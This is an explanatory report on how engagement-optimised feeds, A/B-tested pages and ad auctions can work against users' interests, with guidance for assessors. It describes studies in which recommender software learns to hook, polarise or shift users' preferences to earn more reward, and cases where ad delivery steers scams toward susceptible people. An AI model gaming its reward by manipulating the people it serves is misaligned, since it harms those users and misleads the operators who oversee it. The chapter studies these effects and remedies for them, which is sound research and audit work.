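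Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the algorithm's selection from those posts went against their values (−0.15). It favoured posts expressing conformity, security and tradition over posts expressing care for others. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the Republican figure was slightly positive, so the evidence for a partisan gap is stronger than the evidence that the feed conflicts with everybody's values. Participants noticed the gap between the parties but underestimated how poorly the feed matched their own values.

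To explain the mismatch, the researchers examined how people responded to the posts. Democrats and Republicans both liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched their values much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Replies were only 6.8 per cent of the recorded actions, but Twitter's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. On this account, when a user argues with a post that offends her, the software predicts that she will reply to similar posts and shows her more of them.

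The account fits the invented example of the parking complaint, but there is little evidence for it. The engagement data with value labels cover 961 actions by 149 people. If the 6.8 per cent refers to those actions, the finding about replies rests on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news item from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, went further than the paper and reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper did not find this for likes and reposts.

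People may also be satisfied with a feed that doesn't match their values. Milli and colleagues' participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, and a person who puts caring for others first may still enjoy a post about winning at poker. Both studies support the narrower claim that ranking by engagement promotes some posts people would not choose by their own stated standards. Milli and colleagues found this for political tweets but did not record how users responded to them, so only the later study supports the idea that angry replies are the cause.

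404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported that X did not answer a request for comment. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, responded publicly that it was "no longer true" that the algorithm favoured replies in this way. He added that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger for attention, and that the company had known it. He said that the month before, X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

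This comes from someone who had run the product, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than the 65 or so replies. His account of the repair is harder to accept as it stands. On JOPR's reading of the code, the change adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, making it four times as large, not fifteen. The ordinary reply weight is still ten times the weight of a like. 404 Media's report includes no data on the drop in ragebait.

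Even the older weight is uncertain. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, relayed an early reading in which a reply was worth 27 retweets. Since a like was worth half a retweet, a reply would be worth 54 likes, double the figure in the later study. Platforms often change their weights, so an assessor should ask for a dated copy of the formula with a log of changes and the reason for each.

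### What ranking teaches people to post

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that choosing among existing posts is only half of ranking's effect, because ranking also changes what people post. People can see which of their posts spread. They make more of that kind, others copy them, and those who won't adapt lose their audience. Over time this changes what is available to everyone, including people who never use the ranked feed. Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" and uses the idea to explain how experiments can find little or no short-term change in users' political attitudes while the supply of information still gets worse.

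The article is a commentary and reports no new experiment. Some of the best direct evidence comes from the Facebook documents. Political parties in Europe told the company that the 2018 change had pushed them towards attacking opponents, because positive posts no longer reached people. Staff at one Polish party estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from half to 80 per cent. Parties have an interest in blaming others for their tone, but these parties were describing their own conduct privately to the company and had little to gain from making it sound worse.

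The same process can spoil the signals people use to judge one another. An article in Scientific American describes how people evolved to learn from prestigious people because success was hard to fake. On social media, success is easy to fake, and amplification rewards people who fake it. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents a mathematical model of a related feedback loop. What readers like and reshare affects what ranks highly, which affects what other readers see. In the model, giving likes and reshares more weight amplifies misinformation.

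If Clementson is right, the usual tests understate the harm. Suppose a platform gives half its users a calmer ranking for three months. Newspapers and politicians still write for the other half, so both feeds are drawn from the same angry posts and the measured difference is small. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one has the same weakness, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge of their own study. Once most authors have learned to write angrily, the chronological feed fills with angry posts too, and the measured gap between the feeds can shrink while both get worse. An assessor can partly correct for this by collecting posts from the same publishers before and after a change in the ranking weights, or by comparing publishers who depend heavily on the feed with others who don't.

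### How repeated tests select deceptive designs

Operators also run A/B tests on buttons, prices and sign-up pages. They keep whichever version brings in more money or subscriptions, then test it against a new one. After dozens of rounds, the page may contain features that nobody would have defended, each kept because it increased revenue or subscriptions.

Suppose a company shows two versions of a subscription page to 100,000 visitors each. The plain version signs up 2,000 people, of whom 100 didn't realise that they would have to pay after the free month. The other version puts the price in small grey type, perhaps because the designer thought it looked cleaner, and signs up 2,600 people, of whom 800 didn't realise they would have to pay. A test that counts subscriptions would select the grey type, even though fewer people knowingly subscribed (1,800 rather than 1,900).

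Dark patterns are interfaces that confuse people or steer them into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how strongly these designs affect people's choices. They recruited representative samples of American adults for what looked like a survey about privacy, then offered them a data-protection plan of doubtful value that would start charging after a free period. A control group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as an "accept" button marked as recommended, with no clear option to refuse next to it. A third group faced aggressive ones, such as several screens of information about identity theft that they had to sit through before they could decline.

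In the control group 11 per cent accepted the plan, against 26 per cent with the mild design and 42 per cent with the aggressive one. With dark patterns, raising the plan's price made no real difference. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, so the design must have caused the extra acceptances, and it is hard to believe that one group contained so many more people who wanted the plan than another.

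The aggressive design made people angry, but the mild one did not. A company that tracks both sign-ups and complaints would therefore drop the aggressive version and keep the mild one, which had more than doubled acceptance. People with less education were also more susceptible to the mild design, and an average over all visitors would not show this.

A second experiment tested the tactics separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse worked best. Loaded wording and claims about what other customers were doing worked moderately well, and telling people to act now did not work at all. This partly supports the idea that testing selects for deception, because the most effective tactics were those that stop people from understanding the choice or acting on it. Luguri and Strahilevitz suspected that companies' own tests explain why dark patterns are spreading.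 But they had no access to those tests, and companies also copy each other's pages without testing anything.

An assessor can ask for every version of a page that the team tried, the measure that decided each test, and whatever else the team recorded at the time. If the team recorded only sales, nobody at the company can say whether the page works by informing people or by confusing them. Asking new customers a follow-up question, such as what they will pay next month, takes little effort and would have exposed the problem with the grey type at once.

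### Signs that a proxy has come apart from benefit

Each of the following is a reason to ask the operator for more data, but none proves that a system is harming anyone, since most have innocent explanations.

- The objective rises while users' own ratings stay flat or fall. It is worth checking this by topic and by group, because Twitter's users were content with their ranked feed on average and unhappy with its politics.
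- A heavily weighted action is one that people also take when they are annoyed or confused. Replying and contacting customer support are examples. So is opening an app again because it failed the first time.
- Much of the score comes from passive behaviour such as pausing or letting the next video play.
- An increase in sales comes with more refunds, more early cancellations or more customers who never use what they bought.
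- The gain disappears when the team rewrites the page in plain language or puts the "no" button next to the "yes".
- A short test shows a gain that later reverses, as with Facebook's extra notifications.
- Publishers or advertisers say that they have changed what they make in order to suit the ranking, and don't like the result.
- Removing a signal costs almost no activity, as with Facebook's angry reaction. The operator was then accepting the signal's side effects for very little in return.
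- Staff have reported a harm, and the recorded reason for leaving it alone is that the fix would lower the metric.

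## Working out whether the system gains by changing its users

An assessor can see from the objective which user responses the software is rewarded for, but not how it will get them. A feed can collect more clicks by predicting better what each user likes, or by changing users so that they click more. Changing users usually loses some clicks at first and gains more later, so the assessor needs to know how far into the future rewards are counted in training.

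### A feed with two states

Suppose a feed has only two kinds of item, plain and bait. A new user is neutral, and clicks a plain item with probability 0.5 and bait with probability 0.3. Once she has seen bait, she is hooked and clicks it with probability 0.8 from then on. The numbers are invented, and real users are not this simple.

Software that counts only the next click will show her a plain item. Over H rounds, the expected number of clicks is

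- for plain items throughout: 0.5H
- for bait throughout: 0.3 + 0.8(H − 1)

Over ten rounds, that makes 5.0 clicks for plain items and 7.5 for bait. Bait is ahead after two rounds, by 1.1 to 1.0. The first piece of bait gets 0.2 fewer clicks than a plain item would have, and each later one gets 0.3 more. To learn this, the software needs records in which users who saw bait early clicked more later, and a training method that gives early items credit for later clicks, but it doesn't need any concept of a hooked user.

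Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards by a factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A click one round away counts γ times as much as a click now, a click two rounds away γ² times as much, and so on. If the rounds never end, plain items are worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and bait is worth 0.3 + 0.8γ/(1 − γ). Bait is worth more whenever γ is above 0.4. Its advantage is 2.5 clicks when γ is 0.9, the same as over ten rounds without discounting, and 5.5 clicks when γ is 0.95.

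The operator could give the software a one-off penalty for hooking a user. Over ten rounds, any penalty above 2.5 makes plain items the better choice. Over twenty rounds, bait's advantage over plain items grows to 5.5, so a penalty of 3 that worked in a short trial would fail in a longer one. The operator also has to know when a user has become hooked, which no log records directly.

Setting γ to zero removes the software's incentive to hook users, but most of them can still end up hooked. The software would never choose bait for a neutral user, but many recommender systems show some items at random to collect data. If each round carries a 5 per cent chance of random bait, 40 per cent of users are hooked after ten rounds and 92 per cent after fifty. Once the software's predictions reflect how often these users click bait, it shows them almost nothing else.

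### How short-sighted software can come to plan

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how software that should optimize only for the present can start to optimize for the future. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input, such as a change in who uses a feed or what those people like. An incentive to cause such a change is hidden if the algorithm wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training. They worry that an engineer can reveal a hidden incentive by changing the training method without changing the objective.

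"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" introduces small tests for whether a learning system seeks reward by changing its environment, which can include its users. In one, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now, while cooperating adds a full point to the next round. A learner with a discount factor of zero, which counts only immediate reward, should always defect. If it cooperates, it is acting on an incentive that its designers meant to hide.

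Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners run side by side and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each still had a discount factor of zero. One likely reason is that the replacement step compares learners after earlier cooperation has increased their rewards, so it keeps the ones that cooperated.

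Software can also go wrong without this outer loop of selection. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, again with a discount factor of zero. The software tended to repeat its moves, so a cooperative move usually followed another one, and Q-learning credited it with the reward that the earlier move had produced. A discount factor of zero is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that software ignores the future.

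A company that runs A/B tests also has an outer loop, though Krueger and colleagues did not study this case. Suppose a team compares two short-sighted versions of the two-state feed over ten rounds, and one has a bug that shows every new user bait first. That version gets 7.5 clicks to the other's 5.0, so the team keeps it. Nobody programmed the software to plan ahead, but the test was long enough to have the same effect.

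The researchers also simulated a news feed. Seeing an article on a topic raised a user's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came more often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, and it made users' interests and the mix of users drift faster. At the same accuracy, it caused more drift than ordinary training among learners that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly, but less among weaker learners. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up the whole audience. An operator that surveys its current users could miss this kind of gain, because the people the feed served badly have left.

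Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any changes it made. This brought behaviour almost back to normal in the small tests, but did not work well in the news feed.

### A planner that polarises its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines software designed to plan ahead. The paper uses "user tampering" to mean a strategy of changing a user's opinions through recommendations to get more engagement later.

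The simulated software makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. The simulation also includes polarisation, so each article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click articles from their own side. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts almost as much as the first.

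With left-wing users, the trained software spent roughly the first quarter of the session recommending centrist and left-wing articles, and their responses revealed which way they leaned. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles and got the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists have no opposing side in the simulation, and the software gave them what they already liked.

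A much simpler program earned a similar reward by recommending at random for the first ten rounds and then staying with whichever source had done best. Tampering therefore added little reward, yet the software learned to tamper each time the researchers retrained it. The comparison is imperfect because about a third of the simpler program's random picks also come from the opposing side and polarise the user a little.

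The result depends heavily on the polarisation effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, and they applied it to every partisan user. Without it, recommending articles that people dislike would only lose clicks. They also chose a training method that is proven to reach the best strategy eventually, whereas the deep-learning methods common in industry have no such guarantee. So a commercial system might never find the strategy even if its users could be polarised in this way.

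Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, software exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. An operator can't switch that effect off in real people, but it can in simulated users. It can check for this by training the software on simulated users with and without the effect and comparing the two versions.

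### Predicting the shift before release

An operator can't observe users' preferences directly, and shouldn't have to harm users to find out that a new version is harmful. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating the change in preferences from old records.

The operator first trains a model on logs of what the feed offered each user and what the user picked. The model estimates the user's current preferences, and training adjusts the model until those preferences would explain the user's next choice. The operator then runs the new recommender on the model instead of on people. The recommender offers some items, the model picks one, the estimated preferences change, and the process repeats. After many runs, the operator can predict how the new recommender would change its users' preferences.

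Carroll and colleagues judge the result against two sets of preferences they treat as fairly safe. One is the user's starting preferences, and the other is what those preferences would become under a random feed, a change they call a natural preference shift. They ask how much the user would have valued the items she chose under the new recommender if she had held the safe preferences instead. If the value drops sharply, the recommender has probably changed the user to suit its items. The same comparison can be built into training by making the software's reward the sum of three scores for each item: its value to the user as she is now, as she was at the start, and as she would be after a random feed.

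The test used simulated users whose preferences lie on a circle. Users choose more predictably in two regions of the circle, which creates an incentive for the software to move them there. The table shows total scores for ten-step sessions, averaged over 1,000 sessions.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
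| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning version had the most engagement, but its users were choosing items that would have been worth nothing to them under their original preferences. The short-sighted version moved users in the same direction, though less far. With the penalty, the planning version did best on both measures of safety. The penalty also cut its engagement by 30 per cent, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. That left it below even the ordinary short-sighted version, so a company would need a strong reason to accept the penalty.

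Those figures come from runs in which the researchers knew exactly how their simulated users worked. A real operator would have to rely on a model trained on logs. When the researchers used such a model, the penalised planner still scored higher than the unpenalised one, but the unpenalised planner's estimated total was 7.17, when its true total was 3.36. Such an estimate may be good enough for choosing between two versions, but a reassuring score for a single version is much less reliable.

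The method also needs logs from several quite different recommenders, because the model has to predict reactions to feeds nobody has seen yet. The operator must assume a rule that links preferences to choices. The researchers found that a wrong rule led to poorer predictions of what users picked, and an operator can check those predictions against real data.

Using a random feed as the baseline is harder to defend. In the simulation, even the random feed moved users, and it moved them away from the region where the other recommenders took them. Ashton and Franklin find penalising the wrong kind of shift promising, but they object to using a random feed to define a natural shift, since some users welcome the change a recommender brings about. They suggest the software could show people what it has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them reject it.

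### Taking the user's state out of the reward

A penalty for changing users has to outweigh what the system gains by changing them. Another approach, which builds on the cause-and-effect diagrams from the earlier discussion of incentives, is to calculate the reward so that changing the user never adds to it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use such a diagram to identify what a system may have an incentive to observe or control. In a feed that earns credit for later clicks, a path nearly always leads from the software's choices through the user's preferences to the software's reward.

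*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) removes from the training score any gain that comes from changing the user's preferences. The software works out how those preferences would have developed under some default, such as a random feed, and scores each recommendation as though they had developed that way. If the default leaves the user neutral in the two-state feed, bait now scores 0.3 in every round, or 3.0 over ten rounds, against 5.0 for plain items. Plain items score higher over any number of rounds and with any discount factor, and the operator doesn't have to choose the size of a penalty.

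The software still responds to changes that it didn't plan. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and an ordinary agent would push them into the river. An agent trained in the new way takes the long path and arrives late, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, if another app has already hooked a user, the feed will show her bait, because it has no incentive to hook her or to free her.

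Farquhar and colleagues call things like a person's political beliefs "delicate", because it is hard to write down a good reward for them and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. Removing the system's incentive to influence such beliefs is safe only if they are also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do much damage. They tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' news-feed simulation, with 100 runs of each version. It slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. But some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because people in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see. A more accurate feed shows the same topics more often and so causes more drift, whatever its incentives.

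Two practical problems make this method hard to audit. Over several rounds, experiments alone generally can't measure how much of an effect comes through changes in the user's preferences rather than in other ways, so the operator has to simulate the default or make assumptions about it. The simplest assumption is that preferences stay as they were at some earlier date. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a user who takes up politics of her own accord would then keep getting a feed for her old interests. If the operator updates the preferences from her clicks, those clicks may already reflect the feed's effect on her.

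### What companies have put into use

So far the evidence comes from simulated people, whose psychology the researchers chose. How much of it applies to real feeds depends partly on whether those feeds plan ahead, which a system trained with reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily do. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Russian company VK, report in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that the models that pick candidate items typically learn only to predict the user's next choice. They add that two deployed systems trained with reinforcement learning, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to agree with an existing ranking model and don't optimise long-term reward. Their own music recommender does plan ahead, with a discount factor of 0.9, but they tested it only on recorded data.

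The clearest deployed case of planning is at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes software rewarded for shortening the time until each user next opened the app. For each request, the software sets eight weights, on predicted watch time, likes, comments and so on, which a ranking formula uses to choose videos. It can set different weights for different people, using their age, gender, location and history. Its discount factor is 0.95 per visit, so it plans roughly twenty visits ahead. People opened the app 0.45 per cent more often than under an older way of tuning the weights, and the company has fully launched the software.

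This gain took about 100 days to build up. The published curves can't show whether the software was getting better at predicting its users or the users were forming a habit. Ashton and Franklin describe this as a general difficulty with systems that keep learning from people. Moving both groups onto the same feed after the test and continuing to measure could help separate the two explanations. The gap should close almost at once if only the software had improved, but more slowly if the users had changed.

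*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pinterest system with a shorter horizon. It plans within a single session, with a discount factor of 0.75 per video, so it looks about four videos ahead. An A/B test on 40 million users compared it with a version that ranked videos by the predicted chance that the user would save each one. The planning version's reward was also based on predicted saves. Saves rose by 3.7 per cent, but views of at least ten seconds rose by 15.8 per cent. A likely reason is that longer sessions give the software more chances of a save, so keeping people watching increased the reward even though watching wasn't part of it.

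Pinterest trained this software in a simulator built on the company's existing prediction model, which limits what the software could have learned about changing people. During a simulated session, the stored summary of the user's interests stays fixed, and only the list of recent videos and reactions changes. The software could therefore learn that one video puts people in the mood for another, but not that a month of such videos changes their taste. Ben Ayed and colleagues name planning across sessions as future work.

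A later Kuaishou project openly aims to change how attached a user is to a particular creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes software that is rewarded for moving people from clicking on a creator's videos to watching them properly, then following the creator and finally sending gifts, which bring in revenue. About 3 per cent of the training examples include a click, and only 0.01 per cent include a gift. The software uses the common early steps to learn which people may later send gifts. Many users will be glad to have found a creator they want to support. But the assessor doesn't need a diagram to find the path through the user's state, because the system is designed to use it.

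Operators can also reward delayed effects without reinforcement learning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes Pinterest models trained on whether people came back to items they had saved, counting returns up to seven days later. In a two-month A/B test with about 12 million users in each group, total time spent rose by 0.39 per cent. An operator could truthfully tell an assessor that such a product uses no long-term planning, even though its training rewards what users do up to a week later.

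These live tests show that software which looks further ahead can increase use, sometimes by a lot. They don't show that it does so by changing what people want, because they counted actions and didn't measure preferences before and after. The gains may come from a better choice of videos. RecoMind's test found no change in diversity or fairness, but a group's tastes can shift while both stay the same. In offline tests on a simulator built from Kuaishou's data, giving weight to later visits as well as the next one cut the average time until users returned from 2.00 days to 1.96. One might expect a bigger difference if long-term manipulation were very profitable, but a simulator built from old logs may not reproduce the effect at all.

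### What to ask the operator

Before anyone runs an experiment, an assessor can learn a good deal from design documents about whether a system gains by changing its users. The same question applies to a chatbot that learns from users' ratings.

| Ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The discount factor, and whether a step is one item, one visit or one day | A factor of 0.95 looks ahead about twenty steps, which could mean ten minutes or three weeks |
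| The time window of every training label | A label such as "returned within seven days" rewards delayed effects even without reinforcement learning |
| What the software controls and what it knows about each user | Choosing items for one person from a long history gives it more scope than setting a few weights for everybody |
| Whether the users in the simulator can change | If they can't, the software won't learn there to change them, but later training on live data may teach it |
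| The share of random recommendations | Random items can change users by accident, and short-sighted software will then follow the change |
| How long A/B tests run and which number decides them | A long test can favour versions that invest in changing users |
| Any penalty for shifts, and the baseline behind it | A penalty that works over ten rounds can fail over twenty |

If the answers suggest that the software plans, the assessor can ask the team to train a second version on the same data with the discount factor set to zero, and to compare what the two recommend. If the recommendations are similar, planning probably adds little. The items worth reading are those that the planning version shows despite predicting fewer immediate clicks from them, like the bait in the two-state feed or the right-wing articles in the polarisation study. There will be good reasons for some of these, such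 as adding variety or finding out what a new user likes. For the rest, someone on the team should be able to explain what later gain they produce for the software.

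## Checking whom the advertising reaches

On an advertising platform, software can single out susceptible people without planning ahead or changing anyone. An advertiser may allow every adult in a country to see its advertisement, and the platform picks a small part of that audience through auctions. The platform holds an auction each time it has a space to fill on somebody's screen, so two people in the same audience can see very different advertisements.

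### How the auction picks an audience

Instagram explains in its help pages that the advertisement with the highest "total value" for a given user wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a result, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants. The quality score depends partly on how often people hide the advertisement and whether its wording is sensational. Most advertisers just set a budget, and the platform's software bids for them. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a similar system that ranks advertisements on other websites by bid, campaign goals and quality.

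Suppose an advertiser bids $0.50 a click for a pill that supposedly cures joint pain. A typical user clicks 1 per cent of the time. Someone who has been in pain for years and has tried everything else clicks 4 per cent of the time. Leaving quality aside, showing the advertisement once is worth

- for the typical user: $0.50 × 0.01 = $0.005
- for the susceptible user: $0.50 × 0.04 = $0.02

If a rival advertisement is worth $0.01 for either user, the pill's advertisement loses the auction for the typical user and wins it for the susceptible one. It therefore reaches people in pain even though the advertiser didn't ask for them and nobody at the platform chose them.

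A bid of $0.50 a click beats the rival's $0.01 per showing only for users whose click rate is above 2 per cent ($0.50 × 0.02 = $0.01). To reach the typical user, the advertiser would have to bid more than $1 a click, so a low bid can produce a more susceptible audience than a high one. A test on a random sample would do little to reveal this, because if 5 per cent of the allowed audience is susceptible, the average click rate is 1.15 per cent, barely above the typical user's 1 per cent.

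Rivals also bid different amounts for different people. If other advertisers have little interest in someone, perhaps because she has little to spend, the best rival ad might be worth only $0.004, and she would see the ad for the pill even with a click rate of 1 per cent.

Giving a misleading ad a low quality score helps, but it protects the least interested people first. If the platform deducts $0.004 for misleading wording, the pill ad is still worth $0.016 for the susceptible user. The deduction has to exceed $0.01 before she stops seeing the ad.

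The auction doesn't separate susceptibility from ordinary interest. A keen gardener clicks on advertisements for seeds far more than other people do, and is probably glad to see them. So an uneven audience doesn't prove exploitation. An assessor also has to know what the advertisement sells and what happened to the people who responded.

### What audits of delivery have found

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) showed in *Discrimination through optimization* that Facebook advertisements with identical target audiences could reach very different proportions of men and women. Shortly before, when the US housing department sued Facebook over discriminatory advertising in 2019, the company had replied that the department had "no evidence" that ad delivery played a part. The researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements. Some bodybuilding advertisements went to audiences that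 were over 80 per cent men, and some cosmetics advertisements to audiences over 90 per cent women. In the most extreme job advertisements, lumber work went to an audience that was 90 per cent male and supermarket cashier positions to one that was 85 per cent female.

This could have been the software responding to the clicks of the first few viewers. To check, the researchers made some of the pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw only a white square while the image file still held the picture. The advertisements still reached different groups depending on the hidden picture, so the software had evidently classified the image and predicted who would like it before anybody could react. The budget also affected who saw an advertisement. With the same advertisement and target audience, the share of men fell from over 55 per cent on very low budgets to under 45 per cent on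 high ones, presumably because other advertisers were bidding more for women.

These results describe the system before Meta changed part of it. A 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice requires Meta to bring the mix of people who see a housing advertisement closer to the mix in the audience the advertiser targeted. Meta's software compares the two by gender and estimated race while the advertisement runs, and raises or lowers bids to reduce the difference. Meta has voluntarily extended this to job and credit advertisements.

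Imana and colleagues tested the new system from outside by running 36 pairs of advertisements. They labelled one of each pair as housing, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabelled. The racial mix was more than 10 percentage points off target in all 18 unlabelled advertisements tested for race and within 10 points in all the labelled ones. They had to estimate the target from the labelled advertisements themselves, which flatters the result somewhat. The audience of one advertisement for a hair product gives a clearer picture, because it needs no target:

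| Label on the hair-product advertisement | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

So the system works where the law requires it and much less well where Meta applies it by choice. Across all the pairs, the labelled advertisements also reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12 per cent more.

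The settlement also counts impressions, the number of times an advertisement appears, rather than the number of people who see it. Imana and colleagues point out that an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. A larger limitation for this chapter is that the system corrects only for gender and race, so it would correct nothing if the people in chronic pain were evenly spread across both.

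These audits used advertisements that the researchers placed themselves. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) studied what real users see, by recording the advertisements in the desktop feeds of 132 American users for three months each. Annotators sorted about 32,600 of the advertisements by hand and judged 1.8 per cent to be deceptive, such as those offering a guaranteed monthly income. Of the 132 users, 36 received 80 per cent of the showings of deceptive advertisements. Differences in how much people use Facebook explain only part of this concentration, because 80 per cent of the showings of ordinary advertisements were spread across 60 users.

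Advertisers partly determined who saw what, since those running deceptive and clickbait advertisements more often included older people in their targeting. The researchers therefore looked separately at advertisements open to every American adult. Among these, the share that was deceptive, clickbait, apparently banned or on a sensitive subject such as gambling was 7.7 percentage points higher for people born before 1980 than for younger people. Most of the gap was clickbait, and the difference for deceptive advertisements alone could have been chance. The share of deceptive advertisements was 2.8 points higher for Hispanic participants, but the study had only 16 Hispanic participants, so that result needs repeating. The researchers also couldn't see how much each advertiser spent. Still, the age gap in untargeted advertisements is good evidence that delivery can steer problematic advertisements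 towards a group without the advertiser asking for it.

### Scam advertising on Meta

The best-documented case of harmful ad delivery comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025, in articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In one document, Meta estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. In another, it projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods.

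According to the same documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the software matches advertisements to a user's interests. We would expect this from the auction formula. If one click out of curiosity raises a typical user's estimated rate for such products from 1 to 2.5 per cent, showing her the pill advertisement becomes worth $0.0125, enough to beat the rival advertisement she used to see instead. Reuters gave no figure for how many more scam advertisements people saw after a click.

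Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the documents "present a selective view" of the company's approach. He called the revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, though he declined to give a better one. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. In these replies, Stone disputed the scale of the problem but did not address the claim about clicks.

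Meta's remedy also worked through the auction. According to Reuters, the company banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95 per cent likelihood of fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold had to pay more to win, a policy the company called "penalty bids". Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports afterwards and slightly lower advertising revenue, so the policy probably reduced the total amount of scam advertising.

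The change may have helped the most susceptible users least. If a penalty takes 30 per cent off the value of the pill's bid, the value for a mildly curious user with a click rate of 2.5 per cent falls from $0.0125 to $0.00875, and she stops seeing the advertisement. For the susceptible user, it falls from $0.02 to $0.014, which still wins. Only a penalty of more than half would protect her. Neither Reuters nor Meta reported who was still seeing the advertisements after the change, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened.

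The scammers meant to defraud people. The platform's part in finding victims could have begun as a side effect, but it is harder to call it that after staff had described it in writing. According to the documents, Meta planned to gradually cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods, from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 5.8 per cent in 2027. According to one from February 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take steps that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue. Stone said this was not a hard limit.

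Several lawsuits over scam advertisements followed in 2026. The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in April, and Santa Clara County did so in May. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reported that Rhode Island became the first US state to sue in October. One example in its complaint is a seller who advertised a supposed 45-day cure for Alzheimer's disease in over 2,000 versions. Richards (2026), in *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads*, described a November suit which claims that people who had lost money to cryptocurrency scams then saw advertisements for fake recovery services. That would be an especially cruel result of matching advertisements to interests, but so far it is only an allegation.

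Meta is contesting the cases. It has invoked Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports the federation's argument that the law doesn't protect Meta in this case. In another filing, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), the company said its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping every user from misleading content. Meta has also worked with 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries against scam networks in West Africa, as it announced in *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026).

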